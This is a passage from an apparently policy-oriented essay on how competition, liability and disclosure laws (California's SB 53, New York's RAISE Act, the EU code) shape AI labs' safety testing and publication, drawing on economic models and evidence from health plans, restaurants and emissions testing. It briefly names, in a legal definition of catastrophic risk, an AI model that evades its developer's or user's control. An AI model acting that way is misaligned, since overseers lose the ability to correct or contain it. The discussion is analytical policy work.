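Silence is profitable for A because the firms then compete less for each other's customers. B can raise its price without losing its quality-conscious customers, and A can then raise its own. Greater suspicion among buyers wouldn't make A disclose, because the worse they think A's product is, the less the firms compete. The result depends on customers' concern for quality being related to their location. If it weren't, A would earn only 0.45 by staying silent and would disclose.

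A company that owned both products would have no price war to avoid, so it would not have this reason to stay silent. Guo and Zhao (2009), in *Voluntary Quality Disclosure and Market Interaction*, also find that duopolists reveal less than a monopolist. They then let one duopolist disclose before the other, as labs do when they release models at different times. The first to disclose reveals less than it would if both disclosed together. When disclosure is cheap, the second reveals even less than the first, which is a problem for the "race to the top."

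Prices may also take the place of disclosure. Janssen and Roy argue in *Strategic Disclosure and Signaling of Product Quality with Price Competition* (2011) that two competing firms may both stay silent even when disclosure costs almost nothing, because buyers can learn about quality from each firm's prices. Buyers seem unlikely to learn about AI safety this way. A high price could reflect a model's coding ability or the cost of running it, and is little evidence of whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

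Competition fares better in other models. *Horizontal Product Differentiation* (Janssen and Teteryanikova) finds that competition can restore unravelling when products differ in taste rather than quality. In *Designing Vertical Differentiation with Information* (Carnehl, Sobolev and colleagues, 2026), a third party publishes information about two firms' quality. More precise information makes the products seem more different, which lets the firms charge more. If every customer buys from one firm or the other, publishing the ranking alone is enough to maximize the firms' combined profit.

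The disagreement comes down to whether the disclosed information makes rival products look more alike or more different. Two labs with similar safeguards would have reason to avoid a comparison, while a lab with clearly better safeguards would welcome one. Economic theory therefore doesn't predict, as a general rule, that competing labs will withhold safety information to protect their prices.

### More teams in the race

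*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal version of the race argument. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the first to finish wins everything. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

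A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The letter *e* stands for enmity: at 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and *μ* is less than *e* times the number of teams *n*, every team chooses a safety level of

*μ*/(*en*)

With more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning. A small cut in safety still raises a team's chance by the same amount, but it does less harm on average because that team's AI is less likely to be the one that gets built. So each team cuts safety further.

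The paper also models teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster in each case, calculated from the paper's formulas with an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2. At that *μ*, the range of capabilities is twice as wide as the largest lead a team could gain by dropping all precautions.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
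|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger in every case compared. Knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger because a team that learns it is in a close race takes more risks. When all capabilities are public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead over the second team allows, and that lead is usually smaller when there are more teams.

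Extra teams make the race safer, however, if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With *μ* at 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The model assumes a single winner, a direct tradeoff between safety and speed, and a disaster that depends only on the winner's precautions. But frontier labs release models every few months and can lose customers over a visible failure. Some behavioral evidence supports the model's claim about close races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competing with an opponent chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to the opponent's earlier actions, and those who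 were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. But one lab can also fall behind in a market of two, so the experiment is better evidence about how rivalry affects safety than about how the number of rivals does.

A lab that cuts testing to save time in a race has less to publish, even if it publishes everything it finds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

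Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model also complicates the case for openness, because information about capability raises danger in the model and system cards usually contain some. A test of whether an AI model can break into computer networks measures a risk, but it also shows rivals how good the AI model is. The theoretical model doesn't cover the effect of publishing safeguards, because its teams never learn how careful the others are. However, the authors suggest that sharing technology could build trust and reduce enmity, and they warn that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. Publishing how a lab protects its AI models, while withholding some detail about what they can do, would fit both parts of this advice.

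### More reputation to lose

A large lab may also have more to lose from an accident than a small one. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) gives two reasons. Regulation tends to be stricter for companies that train models with a lot of computing power, and a model with hundreds of millions of users is more likely to have its faults found than one from a little-known lab.

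The paper assumes that an incumbent has to meet a stricter safety standard than a newcomer to protect its reputation, and works out how this affects competition. Each company trains a model on data that teaches it partly to perform well and partly to behave safely. Meeting the stricter standard lowers the incumbent's performance somewhat, so the newcomer can match it with less data, and needs only a finite amount even if the incumbent's supply is unlimited. With settings based on language models, there is a middle range in which a tenfold increase in the incumbent's data raises the amount the newcomer needs only about 5.6-fold.

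A dominant lab's caution may help less careful labs enter the market, so the concentration that produced it might not last. The assumed difference in standards is also about how safe the models are, not what labs publish. A lab with a valuable reputation has good reason to test a model before customers find its faults, but it also has reason to keep bad results private.

### From the models to AI labs

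Today's market is already close to a duopoly, with Anthropic and OpenAI taking most of the money. In Levin, Peck and Ye's model, two competing firms disclose less than a single owner of both products would. The model is therefore a better argument for disclosure under a monopoly or a cartel than under a few dominant labs. It also doesn't predict what would happen if a market of five labs shrank to two, since Levin, Peck and Ye say that extending it beyond two firms is not straightforward.

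The argument's assumption that good news is expensive to prove does fit AI. If disclosure were free, both the duopolists and the cartel in the model would reveal everything. Levin and colleagues describe a drug company with private evidence that its drug also works for a second disease. The company already believes this but can't advertise it without running costly trials, so the trials are a cost of disclosure. A lab that trusts its own safety tests but pays for outside evaluation to convince customers is in a similar position.

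The model also leaves out the proprietary cost of disclosure, which is that rivals can learn from what a firm publishes. A single owner of both products would only have to worry about possible newcomers. Adding 0.05 to the duopolists' cost and nothing to the cartel's widens the gap between them considerably. The proprietary cost is probably the best reason to think the result applies to AI, and it explains why labs might redact technical details.

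Whether customers will pay for safety is more doubtful. In the model, a firm earns back the cost of disclosure only because buyers value quality. If they valued it half as much, the duopolists would disclose nothing and the cartel would disclose only the top 22 percent of results. If they valued it a third as much, neither would disclose anything.

| Calculation from the model, with a base disclosure cost of 0.1 | Disclosed by two competitors | Disclosed by one owner |
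|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 39% | 56% |
| Rivals' learning costs each competitor a further 0.05 | 14% | 56% |
| Buyers value quality half as much | 0% | 22% |
| Buyers value quality a third as much | 0% | 0% |

Market structure matters most for risks that customers care about and least for harm to outsiders, since a monopolist has no more reason than a duopolist to consider outsiders' losses.

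Leaving outsiders out of the model also undermines its finding that firms disclose too much. In the model, information about quality only helps customers choose between two products, and that help is worth less than the disclosure cost of 0.1. If the same information let a government prepare for an attack, or let other researchers fix a dangerous flaw, it could be worth many times the cost. Bad results would be the most useful for those purposes, but the cartel still hides roughly the worst 44 percent, despite disclosing more.

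## The case that law and liability matter more than market structure

The main reason to think the law matters more than the number of labs is that the worst harms from AI would be externalities. They would fall on outsiders, who have no practical way to pay a lab in advance to look for dangers in its models.

Suppose it costs $10 million to test whether a model could help someone release a pathogen. Customers would pay a total of $2 million more for a model that passed, and a warning would be worth $100 million to everyone else. Whether the market has one lab or twenty, labs could collect at most $2 million in total from the test, so it would lose money even though it is worth about ten times its cost. A merger or breakup would change who gets the $2 million, but only something outside the market, such as legal liability, can make labs take the $100 million into account.

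The law can do this by making labs pay for the harm they cause, or by ordering them to test their models and publish the results. (It can also set minimum safety levels, which bear on spending more than on disclosure.)

Labs have taken some of these precautions without a legal duty. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year. The argument therefore predicts too little testing and disclosure, rather than none. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law.

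### Making labs pay for harm

In theory, a lab that had to pay for all the harm it caused would take the right amount of care whatever its market share. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines what prevents this in practice and whether insurers could help. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

One obstacle to relying on liability is that a company can't pay out more than it has. Lawyers call a company that can't cover the damages it owes judgment-proof. If a lab has $50 billion in assets, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $1 billion. But the lab expects to pay only $50 million, so liability gives it no reason to spend more than that on removing the danger. Merging with an equally rich rival would raise its expected payment to $100 million, so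 concentration helps a little, but 90 percent of the expected damage would still be left out.

Trout finds several other distortions in frontier AI. Safety research has high upfront costs, and rivals benefit from it without paying. A race for market share skews what labs spend their research money on. An accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage the whole industry's reputation, so the careless lab would bear only part of the harm. Young companies also tend to be overconfident. Some of these problems come from competition itself, so market structure still matters even with liability law.

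Trout sees much less for insurers to correct when risks are small or accidents involve a product's users, because market pressure already reinforces liability there. Insurers could help most with rare disasters that hit outsiders. An insurer that would have to pay for such a disaster has good reason to inspect the lab, charge more for weak safeguards and refuse to cover the worst risks. But critics point to insurers that underpriced risk to win business, or even encouraged clients to hide information. Trout prefers a legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, designed to produce a single specialized insurer for a few major developers, ideally one owned by its policyholders.

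Even if this worked, the insurer would learn about the risks and the public might not. Liability gives a lab a reason to find and fix flaws, but not to disclose them. Publishing a bad test result could even help a plaintiff prove that the lab knew of the danger. Publication therefore needs separate rules.

### What labs must publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first US law on frontier AI safety. The act applies to "frontier developers," meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue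 in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. The report must include basic details such as a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but these are uninformative about safety. Only large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information is enough. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

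The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

Labs report some information only to the state of California. Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. Large developers also send summaries to the office, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. California exempts both kinds of report from its public records law, though the office must publish anonymized information about incidents every year from 2027. Labs may also redact trade secrets and sensitive security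 details from what they publish if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

Earlier drafts of the law were stricter. One would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the enacted law doesn't require them. Amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and meant that risk assessments for internal models would no longer be public, according to another analysis from the California Legislature.

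New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will not bind developers until January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned it with California's law. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the two laws share the same size thresholds and most of the same publication duties. The bill text from the New York State Senate differs from California's law mainly in enforcement. Labs have 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum fine rises to $3 million after a first violation. Large developers must also share the cost of running the scheme.

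Companies can use the European Union's voluntary general-purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk." The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and there is no revenue test. Signatories write a safety framework and a report on each model, but they send these mainly to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only summaries.

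The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments from AI companies. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories). The accord has no legal force, as the title of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) indicates. It originally had no deadlines, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed on some. By December 31, 2026, each is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and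 none of the five commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

| Rule | State in December 2026 | Who has the main duties | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments and results |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same thresholds as California | Nearly the same as in California |
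| EU Code of Practice | In operation; signing is voluntary | Signatories whose models have systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Mainly summaries |
| White House accord | Voluntary; first deadline December 31, 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX | A timeline for safety controls, but no promised audit results |

### Publishing the minimum

A lab can comply with these rules without telling the public much. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of laws including SB 53. The framework also serves as the company's public summary under the EU code.

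OpenAI's framework describes three tiers of danger each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. A model reaches the second tier for weapons, for example, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. But its approach to manipulation is still exploratory, and on outside testing it says only that it "may" seek experts' input. SB 53 allows this because it requires labs to describe their approach to outside testing and report how much took place, but not to arrange any.

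Under SB 53, California can fine a large lab for breaking its own safety framework. OpenAI has named the new document as that framework, and said in announcing it that the older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework therefore seem to carry less legal risk, although the law's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk might still cover them. Laws like this give labs a reason to promise less, since they can be punished for breaking their promises.

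The fines are also small. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. A lab that obeys SB 53 probably does so to avoid a public lawsuit or stricter legislation, rather than because it can't afford the penalty.

Still, even minimum disclosure rules can restore commercial pressure that weakens when labs withhold information. Customers may never notice that a system card leaves out outside testing. If every large lab has to report how much outside testing it used, customers can easily compare an answer of "none" with a rival's. The ban on false statements also makes good results somewhat more believable. A monopolist's customers would have no rival report to compare, but the monopolist would still have to publish its own.

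This reply depends on customers using the information, and compulsory grades in other industries can help show whether they would. It also suggests that law and competition work better together than alone. The law sets the minimum a lab must publish, and competition may affect how much more it chooses to reveal.

### Compliance costs and new labs

Disclosure laws could also make the market more concentrated. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year regardless of a lab's size. That is 2 percent of revenue for a lab that takes in $500 million, but about 0.015 percent for Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue rate. A newcomer might have to hire lawyers and risk assessors before it has many customers.

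Laws usually use size thresholds to spare smaller companies. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Both states exempt smaller frontier developers from the expensive duties, and only large developers can be fined for disclosure violations.

The drawback is that revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a lab's models are. A well-funded newcomer could train a model as capable as the leaders' before it earned $500 million, though if it were part of a big company, its affiliates' revenue would count too. A developer that built a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would escape the law altogether. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future, and California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1,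 2027.

Revenue thresholds also make the law's reach depend on market structure. If two independent labs split $8 billion in revenue equally, both have to publish safety frameworks and risk assessments. If twenty labs split it equally, each earns $400 million and none has to. Today's leaders are far above the threshold, so this matters little for now. But getting disclosure in a crowded market through laws like SB 53 would require a lower threshold, which would bring back the problem of compliance costs.

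### When a duty to publish discourages testing

A badly designed disclosure law can leave the public knowing less than it would with no law. Matthews and Postlewaite showed why in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). In their model, a seller decides whether to test its product, and buyers can't see whether it has. The seller may test and reveal the result if disclosure is voluntary, but avoid testing if the law requires it to publish whatever it finds.

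The earlier example of unravelling, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, shows how this works. Suppose that sellers don't know their own quality, that a test costs 5, and that buyers expect nobody to test. Buyers then pay 50 for an untested product. If disclosure is voluntary, a seller can test in secret and publish only a result above 50. Half the time it publishes and earns 75 on average, and half the time it stays silent and earns 50. Its overall average is 62.5, which is 12.5 more than it would earn without testing, so the test is worth its cost of 5.

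Once buyers realize that sellers are testing, unravelling begins. In the end every seller tests, and only the worst results stay hidden.

Now suppose the law requires sellers to publish every test result. A seller that tests earns its true quality, which is 50 on average, the same as it would earn without testing. Testing costs 5, so the seller doesn't test. Buyers aren't suspicious of a seller that publishes nothing, because they know it would have had to publish a bad result. Testing was profitable only because sellers could hide bad results, which the law now prevents.

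The example assumes that sellers start with no idea of their quality and that testing has no other use. Labs also test models to fix them, so they have a reason to keep testing under any disclosure rule. The danger is greatest for tests that bring a lab little beyond a publishable result, such as outside experts repeating the lab's own tests.

A duty to test as well as publish would prevent labs from avoiding disclosure by not testing. In the example, every seller would pay 5 and buyers would learn every result. That would be a waste if the information only helped buyers choose between products, but not if it helped outsiders avoid a disaster. The law would also have to specify the tests, or a lab could comply by running one that almost any model would pass.

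SB 53 requires a large lab to describe in a framework how it assesses catastrophic risks, carry out the assessments it has promised and publish summaries of the results. The lab can't decline to test, but it largely chooses which tests to run and how demanding they are. Tests outside the framework don't trigger the same duty to publish. A lab can therefore investigate a possible risk without committing in advance to disclose what it finds, but it can also keep bad results private. The confidential reports on internal models may discourage testing less than publication would, but only the state sees them.

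Labs could agree on common tests instead of each setting its own, though they might want an antitrust exemption first. A regulator could also write the tests. New York may be closest to doing so, because the RAISE Act requires labs to describe their methods "in detail" and, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules.

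## Do firms with more rivals disclose more? Evidence from other industries

Economic models give different answers about whether rivals lead a firm to disclose or withhold information, and the result depends on conditions that nobody has measured for AI labs. Some other industries have had voluntary disclosure for decades, in enough separate local markets to compare those with few competitors to those with many. American health insurance provides the most direct test.

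### Health plans

A health maintenance organization (HMO) is an insurer that mostly covers treatment by doctors in its own network. It can limit which doctors and treatments patients get, and patients find its quality hard to judge. In 1991 the National Committee for Quality Assurance, a nonprofit, began sending physicians and other experts to inspect any HMO that applied. It published the result even when it rejected the HMO. Applying cost $10,000, plus $20,000 to $90,000 in preparation. By the end of 1998 only 36 percent of HMOs had applied, but they covered 69 percent of HMO patients.

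In *Competition and disclosure incentives*, Jin compared application rates across about 3,000 US counties from 1991 to 1998, when the average HMO's number of rivals per county rose from about five to about ten. Jin followed the same counties over time and adjusted for differences in costs and demand. Each additional HMO in a county was associated with a drop of 0.75 percentage points in the share that applied. In a separate analysis of individual HMOs, those with one more rival were about 10 percent less likely to apply for the first time in any given quarter.

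According to the county estimate, going from three HMOs to ten would lower the share that applied by about five percentage points. If the share started at 36 percent, the number of applicants would rise from about one to three, and the number of HMOs that did not apply would rise from about two to seven. Patients would have more inspected plans to choose from, even though a smaller share had agreed to an inspection. That might suit a patient, who needs only one good plan, but it is less reassuring for AI safety, where any one of the untested models could cause a disaster.

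Jin's explanation is that HMOs used disclosure to stand out from their rivals. Once several competitors are accredited, one more accreditation attracts less attention, and a plan may do better by saving the money. Consistent with this, counties with more plans got their first applicant sooner and were more likely to have at least one, but were less likely to have every plan apply. These patterns are weaker evidence than they seem, because chance alone would produce them. If each plan had a 36 percent chance of applying regardless of what its rivals did, at least one would apply in 74 percent of counties with three plans and 99 percent of counties with ten.

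A better test is whether HMOs copied their rivals. Neighboring HMOs might make the same choice only because they face the same local conditions, so Jin also looked at HMOs that belonged to the rivals' chains but operated elsewhere. For an HMO that competed with Kaiser in California, for example, Jin used the decisions of Kaiser HMOs in other parts of the country. HMOs with many rivals tended to do the opposite of what their rivals did, while those with very few showed weak signs of copying.

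This bears on the "race to the top," which assumes that labs copy each other's disclosures. Frontier labs have only two or three close rivals, and Jin's estimates don't settle what happens at that number. In the version with sister plans, copying gives way to its opposite at about four rivals. In the version with rivals' own decisions, it does so at fewer than one. (Both figures are calculations from Jin's estimates, which are imprecise in this range.)

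Jin describes the main result as a correlation. HMOs chose where to operate, and those that disclosed may have preferred areas with little competition. More competitive areas may also have differed in ways the data didn't capture.

Evidence from online shopping partly supports the view that competition encourages disclosure. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2015), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, studied eBay's "top rated seller" badge in Britain, using cases where sellers gained or lost it. The badge increased demand more in competitive markets and for sellers without a long record, as the argument about challengers predicts. But it was worth more when few other sellers in the category had one, which fits Jin's explanation. A crowded market can therefore make a certificate very valuable to the first sellers who get it but much less valuable to later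 ones.

### Company forecasts

Public companies often volunteer forecasts of their profits and investment, which anyone can later compare with the results. Li's study of these forecasts found that companies disclosed more when new rivals threatened to enter the market and less when existing rivals were stronger. It also examined the forecasts' quality and found that competition made profit forecasts less optimistic and investment forecasts less pessimistic. Industry leaders responded less than other firms, so evidence about the average company may overstate how much a dominant lab would react.

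Li couldn't observe potential competition directly, so the study built separate scores for potential and existing competition from nine industry measures, including the capital firms need, the market share of the four largest and profit margins. Karuna (2010), in *Discussion of The impact of product market competition*, considers the findings inconclusive because each measure can reflect both kinds of competition. The need for expensive factories, for instance, discourages newcomers and may also mean an industry has fewer existing firms. Li's data also left out most private companies, which can make an industry look more concentrated than it is. But firms' past forecasting didn't predict later changes in competition, which is some evidence that disclosure wasn't changing competition.

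Other research on company reports also finds different effects on quantity and quality. *Product market competition and the disclosure of supply chain information* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that Chinese manufacturers in more competitive industries disclosed less about their supply chains from 2010 to 2016. This fits the proprietary cost theory of disclosure, since competitors could use such details. But *The impact of product market competition on earnings quality* (2013) found that US manufacturers facing more competition had better-quality earnings reports from 1996 to 2005. Firms in concentrated industries tend to write longer risk sections in their annual reports, but their text is more similar to their competitors' text. A long system card from a dominant lab might likewise contain little that is specific to its model.

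### Restaurants

Having many rivals was evidently not enough to make restaurants disclose their hygiene scores. Los Angeles County had about 20,000 restaurants in the late 1990s. County inspectors scored every restaurant's hygiene, and a clean one could have posted its score in the window. But Dranove and Jin note that restaurants have usually not disclosed such reports until regulation required it.

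In January 1998, after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County began giving each restaurant a letter-grade card at its next inspection. Some cities required restaurants to post the card, while others left the choice to the owner. Jin and Leslie compared the two policies in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, using inspection and sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Their study tests how much a legal duty to disclose adds in a crowded market once someone trustworthy has measured quality and put it in a simple form. It doesn't compare markets with different numbers of rivals.

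| Estimated change after grade cards | Posting required | Posting optional |
|---|---|---|
| Average hygiene score (out of 100) | +4.4 | +3.25 |
| Revenue of A-grade restaurants | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Revenue of B-grade restaurants | +0.7% | Not clearly different from A |
| Revenue of C-grade restaurants | −1% | Not clearly different from A |

Before the cards were introduced, changes in a restaurant's hygiene score did not affect its revenue. Afterward, hygiene scores rose almost as much where posting was optional as where it was compulsory. This seems to suggest that a credible standard format is enough without compulsion, but Jin and Leslie caution that restaurants may have cleaned up because they expected posting to become compulsory. By the end of 1998, cities with 80 percent of the restaurants had made posting compulsory.

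The revenue figures are less favorable to voluntary disclosure, because lower grades did not clearly reduce restaurants' revenue where posting was optional. Jin and Leslie suggest that news coverage had led customers to think posting was compulsory everywhere, so customers assumed a restaurant without a card hadn't been inspected yet. A restaurant that withheld a B could then pass for one awaiting inspection, much as a seller that withholds bad test results can pass for one that has never tested.

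Higher scores may also exaggerate the improvement in hygiene. After the county introduced the cards, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest A, probably because inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. Jin and Leslie's evidence of a real improvement was a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that this finding doesn't hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grading began, and admissions were already falling from that peak. The original method produces the same "effect" in nearby counties that never changed their grading.

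In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell relative to the rest of California, but accept that the fall is insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue, so those still stand.

*Incomplete Disclosure* studied a voluntary restaurant grading system and found that the better A-grade restaurants often didn't post their grades, while weaker A's and better B's did. The paper attributes this to top restaurants using silence to show that they don't need the grade. If the best and the worst restaurants both stay silent, customers can't assume that silence means poor quality, and unravelling stalls.

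### When the customer chooses the inspector

New York State relies on private garages to test cars' emissions, and most of these garages also do repairs. The state sets the price of a test, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can attract drivers with an easier test but not a cheaper one. An owner whose car failed was 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a returning customer can spend thousands of dollars on repairs.

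In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analyzed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted the other garages within 0.2 miles of each one. After adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage and for the area, they found that each additional nearby garage raised the chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars fail, so this small increase amounts to about one extra pass for every 80 failures. The first nearby garage had roughly three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth.

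Several comparisons make it unlikely that pass rates were higher in areas with many garages simply because the cars there were cleaner. Having more garages nearby didn't raise pass rates at garages that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as a police department's. The effect was concentrated among cars built before 2001, for which looser test rules made it easier to hide a fault by erasing the car's stored error codes. It was close to zero for newer cars and for luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages. Garages in their first year of testing responded about four times as strongly as established ones.

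These comparisons make the study the most convincing of those on competition, although the garages' locations were not random. Its main limitation is the fixed price. If garages could also attract customers by charging less, they might have less need to cheat.

Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that found a similar pattern among carmakers, who cheated more on emissions when competition was fierce. Volkswagen's cars had devices that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them.

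An AI lab that hires an outside evaluator is in a similar position to the car owner. It chooses and pays the evaluator and can switch to another for its next model, while outsiders would bear most of the harm from a test that was too easy. More evaluators could therefore make testing more lenient. Something similar happened with credit ratings, where bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Bennett and colleagues cite a study by Becker and Milbourn, which found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market.

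Published results can be misleading even if every evaluator is honest. Dranove and Jin describe a model by Skreta and Veldkamp in which sellers collect several ratings and publish selectively. Suppose each evaluator's safety score for an AI model is off by a random amount, equally likely to be anywhere from 10 points too low to 10 points too high. A lab that hires one evaluator and always publishes the score will be right on average. If it hires three and publishes only the highest score, it will overstate the AI model's safety by 5 points on average.

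Unlike a car owner, who needs only the certificate, a lab also wants customers and governments to believe the result, so an evaluator known for easy passes would be less useful to it. Dranove and Jin doubt that reputation solves the problem. It can take years to tell honest mistakes from deliberate favors, and in one model they review, agencies inflate ratings more when more buyers take the ratings at face value.

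An evaluator with fifty possible clients can risk offending one of them, but an evaluator of frontier models may have only three or four. Concentration among labs would then weaken outside testing in the same way that competition among evaluators does, by giving the evaluator more to lose when a client leaves.

Governments have some ways to counter this pressure. New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its garages in 2010 and, with help from consumer complaints, suspended 109 garages' licenses and revoked 66. An equivalent for AI might be to give evaluators a model with a known flaw and see whether they report it. Another remedy is to have someone other than the seller choose and pay the tester. *Consumer Reports* can do this by buying a car at a dealership, but nobody can buy an unreleased AI model, so an independent evaluator would still need the lab's permission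 or a law granting access.

### Which findings apply to AI labs

Large companies that buy AI resemble employers that buy health insurance for their staff. Jin reports that some employers, such as Xerox, required or requested accreditation from the HMOs they dealt with. The accrediting body also sold detailed quality statistics, mainly to employers, for $800 to $3,000 a year. Large AI customers could make similar demands of AI labs.

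Ordinary chatbot users are more like individual patients. In the research Jin reviews, consumers seemed to respond to a health plan's overall rating but not to the specific measures behind it. A system card is closer to those specific measures, and AI has no equivalent of the county inspector who turns such details into one trusted grade. Competition for consumers therefore probably puts less pressure on labs to disclose than competition for business customers does.

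The industries also differ in who bears the harm. In health insurance and restaurants, customers bear most of it. In emissions testing, everyone who breathed the air bore it, and competition led garages to give customers what they wanted at the public's expense. Tests of whether a model leaks a client's data are more like the restaurant grades, while tests of whether it could help a terrorist are more like the emissions tests.

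Financial forecasts are the least similar to safety reports. A company, its investors and its rivals all learn within about a year whether its profit forecast was right, which may be part of why competition made forecasts less biased. A lab's claim that its model could not help someone build a biological weapon might be wrong for years before anyone found out.

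## Does market power raise or lower spending on safety?

A lab can only report the results of tests it has paid for, so its spending on safety limits what it can disclose. A dominant lab has more money for tests and safeguards than a lab in a price war, but it may have less reason to spend it. Economists usually study this trade-off in terms of product quality or innovation, and a few have measured it in industries where poor quality injures people.

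### Customers on the edge of leaving

A monopolist with one product chooses its quality to suit its marginal buyers, those who would leave if the product became slightly worse or more expensive. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, attributes this to prices, which don't reflect how much keener customers value quality.

Suppose a monopoly lab has twenty potential customers. Ten are hospitals that would pay $100 for its model, and $30 more if it had a safeguard. The other ten are game studios that would pay $60, and $5 more for the safeguard. The safeguard costs the lab $15 per customer. Without it, the lab does best by charging everyone $60, which brings in $1,200. With it, the lab could charge everyone $65 and keep $1,000 after the cost of the safeguard, or sell only to the hospitals at $130 and keep $1,150. So the lab leaves the safeguard out, even though the customers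 value it at $350 in total and providing it to all of them would cost $300.

The lab can also make the opposite mistake and add a safeguard that costs more than it is worth. If the studios would pay $20 more for the safeguard and the hospitals only $5, the lab would add it, even though it would cost $300 and be worth only $250. To correct the lab, a regulator would need to know what the average customer would pay, which Spence notes is hard to find out.

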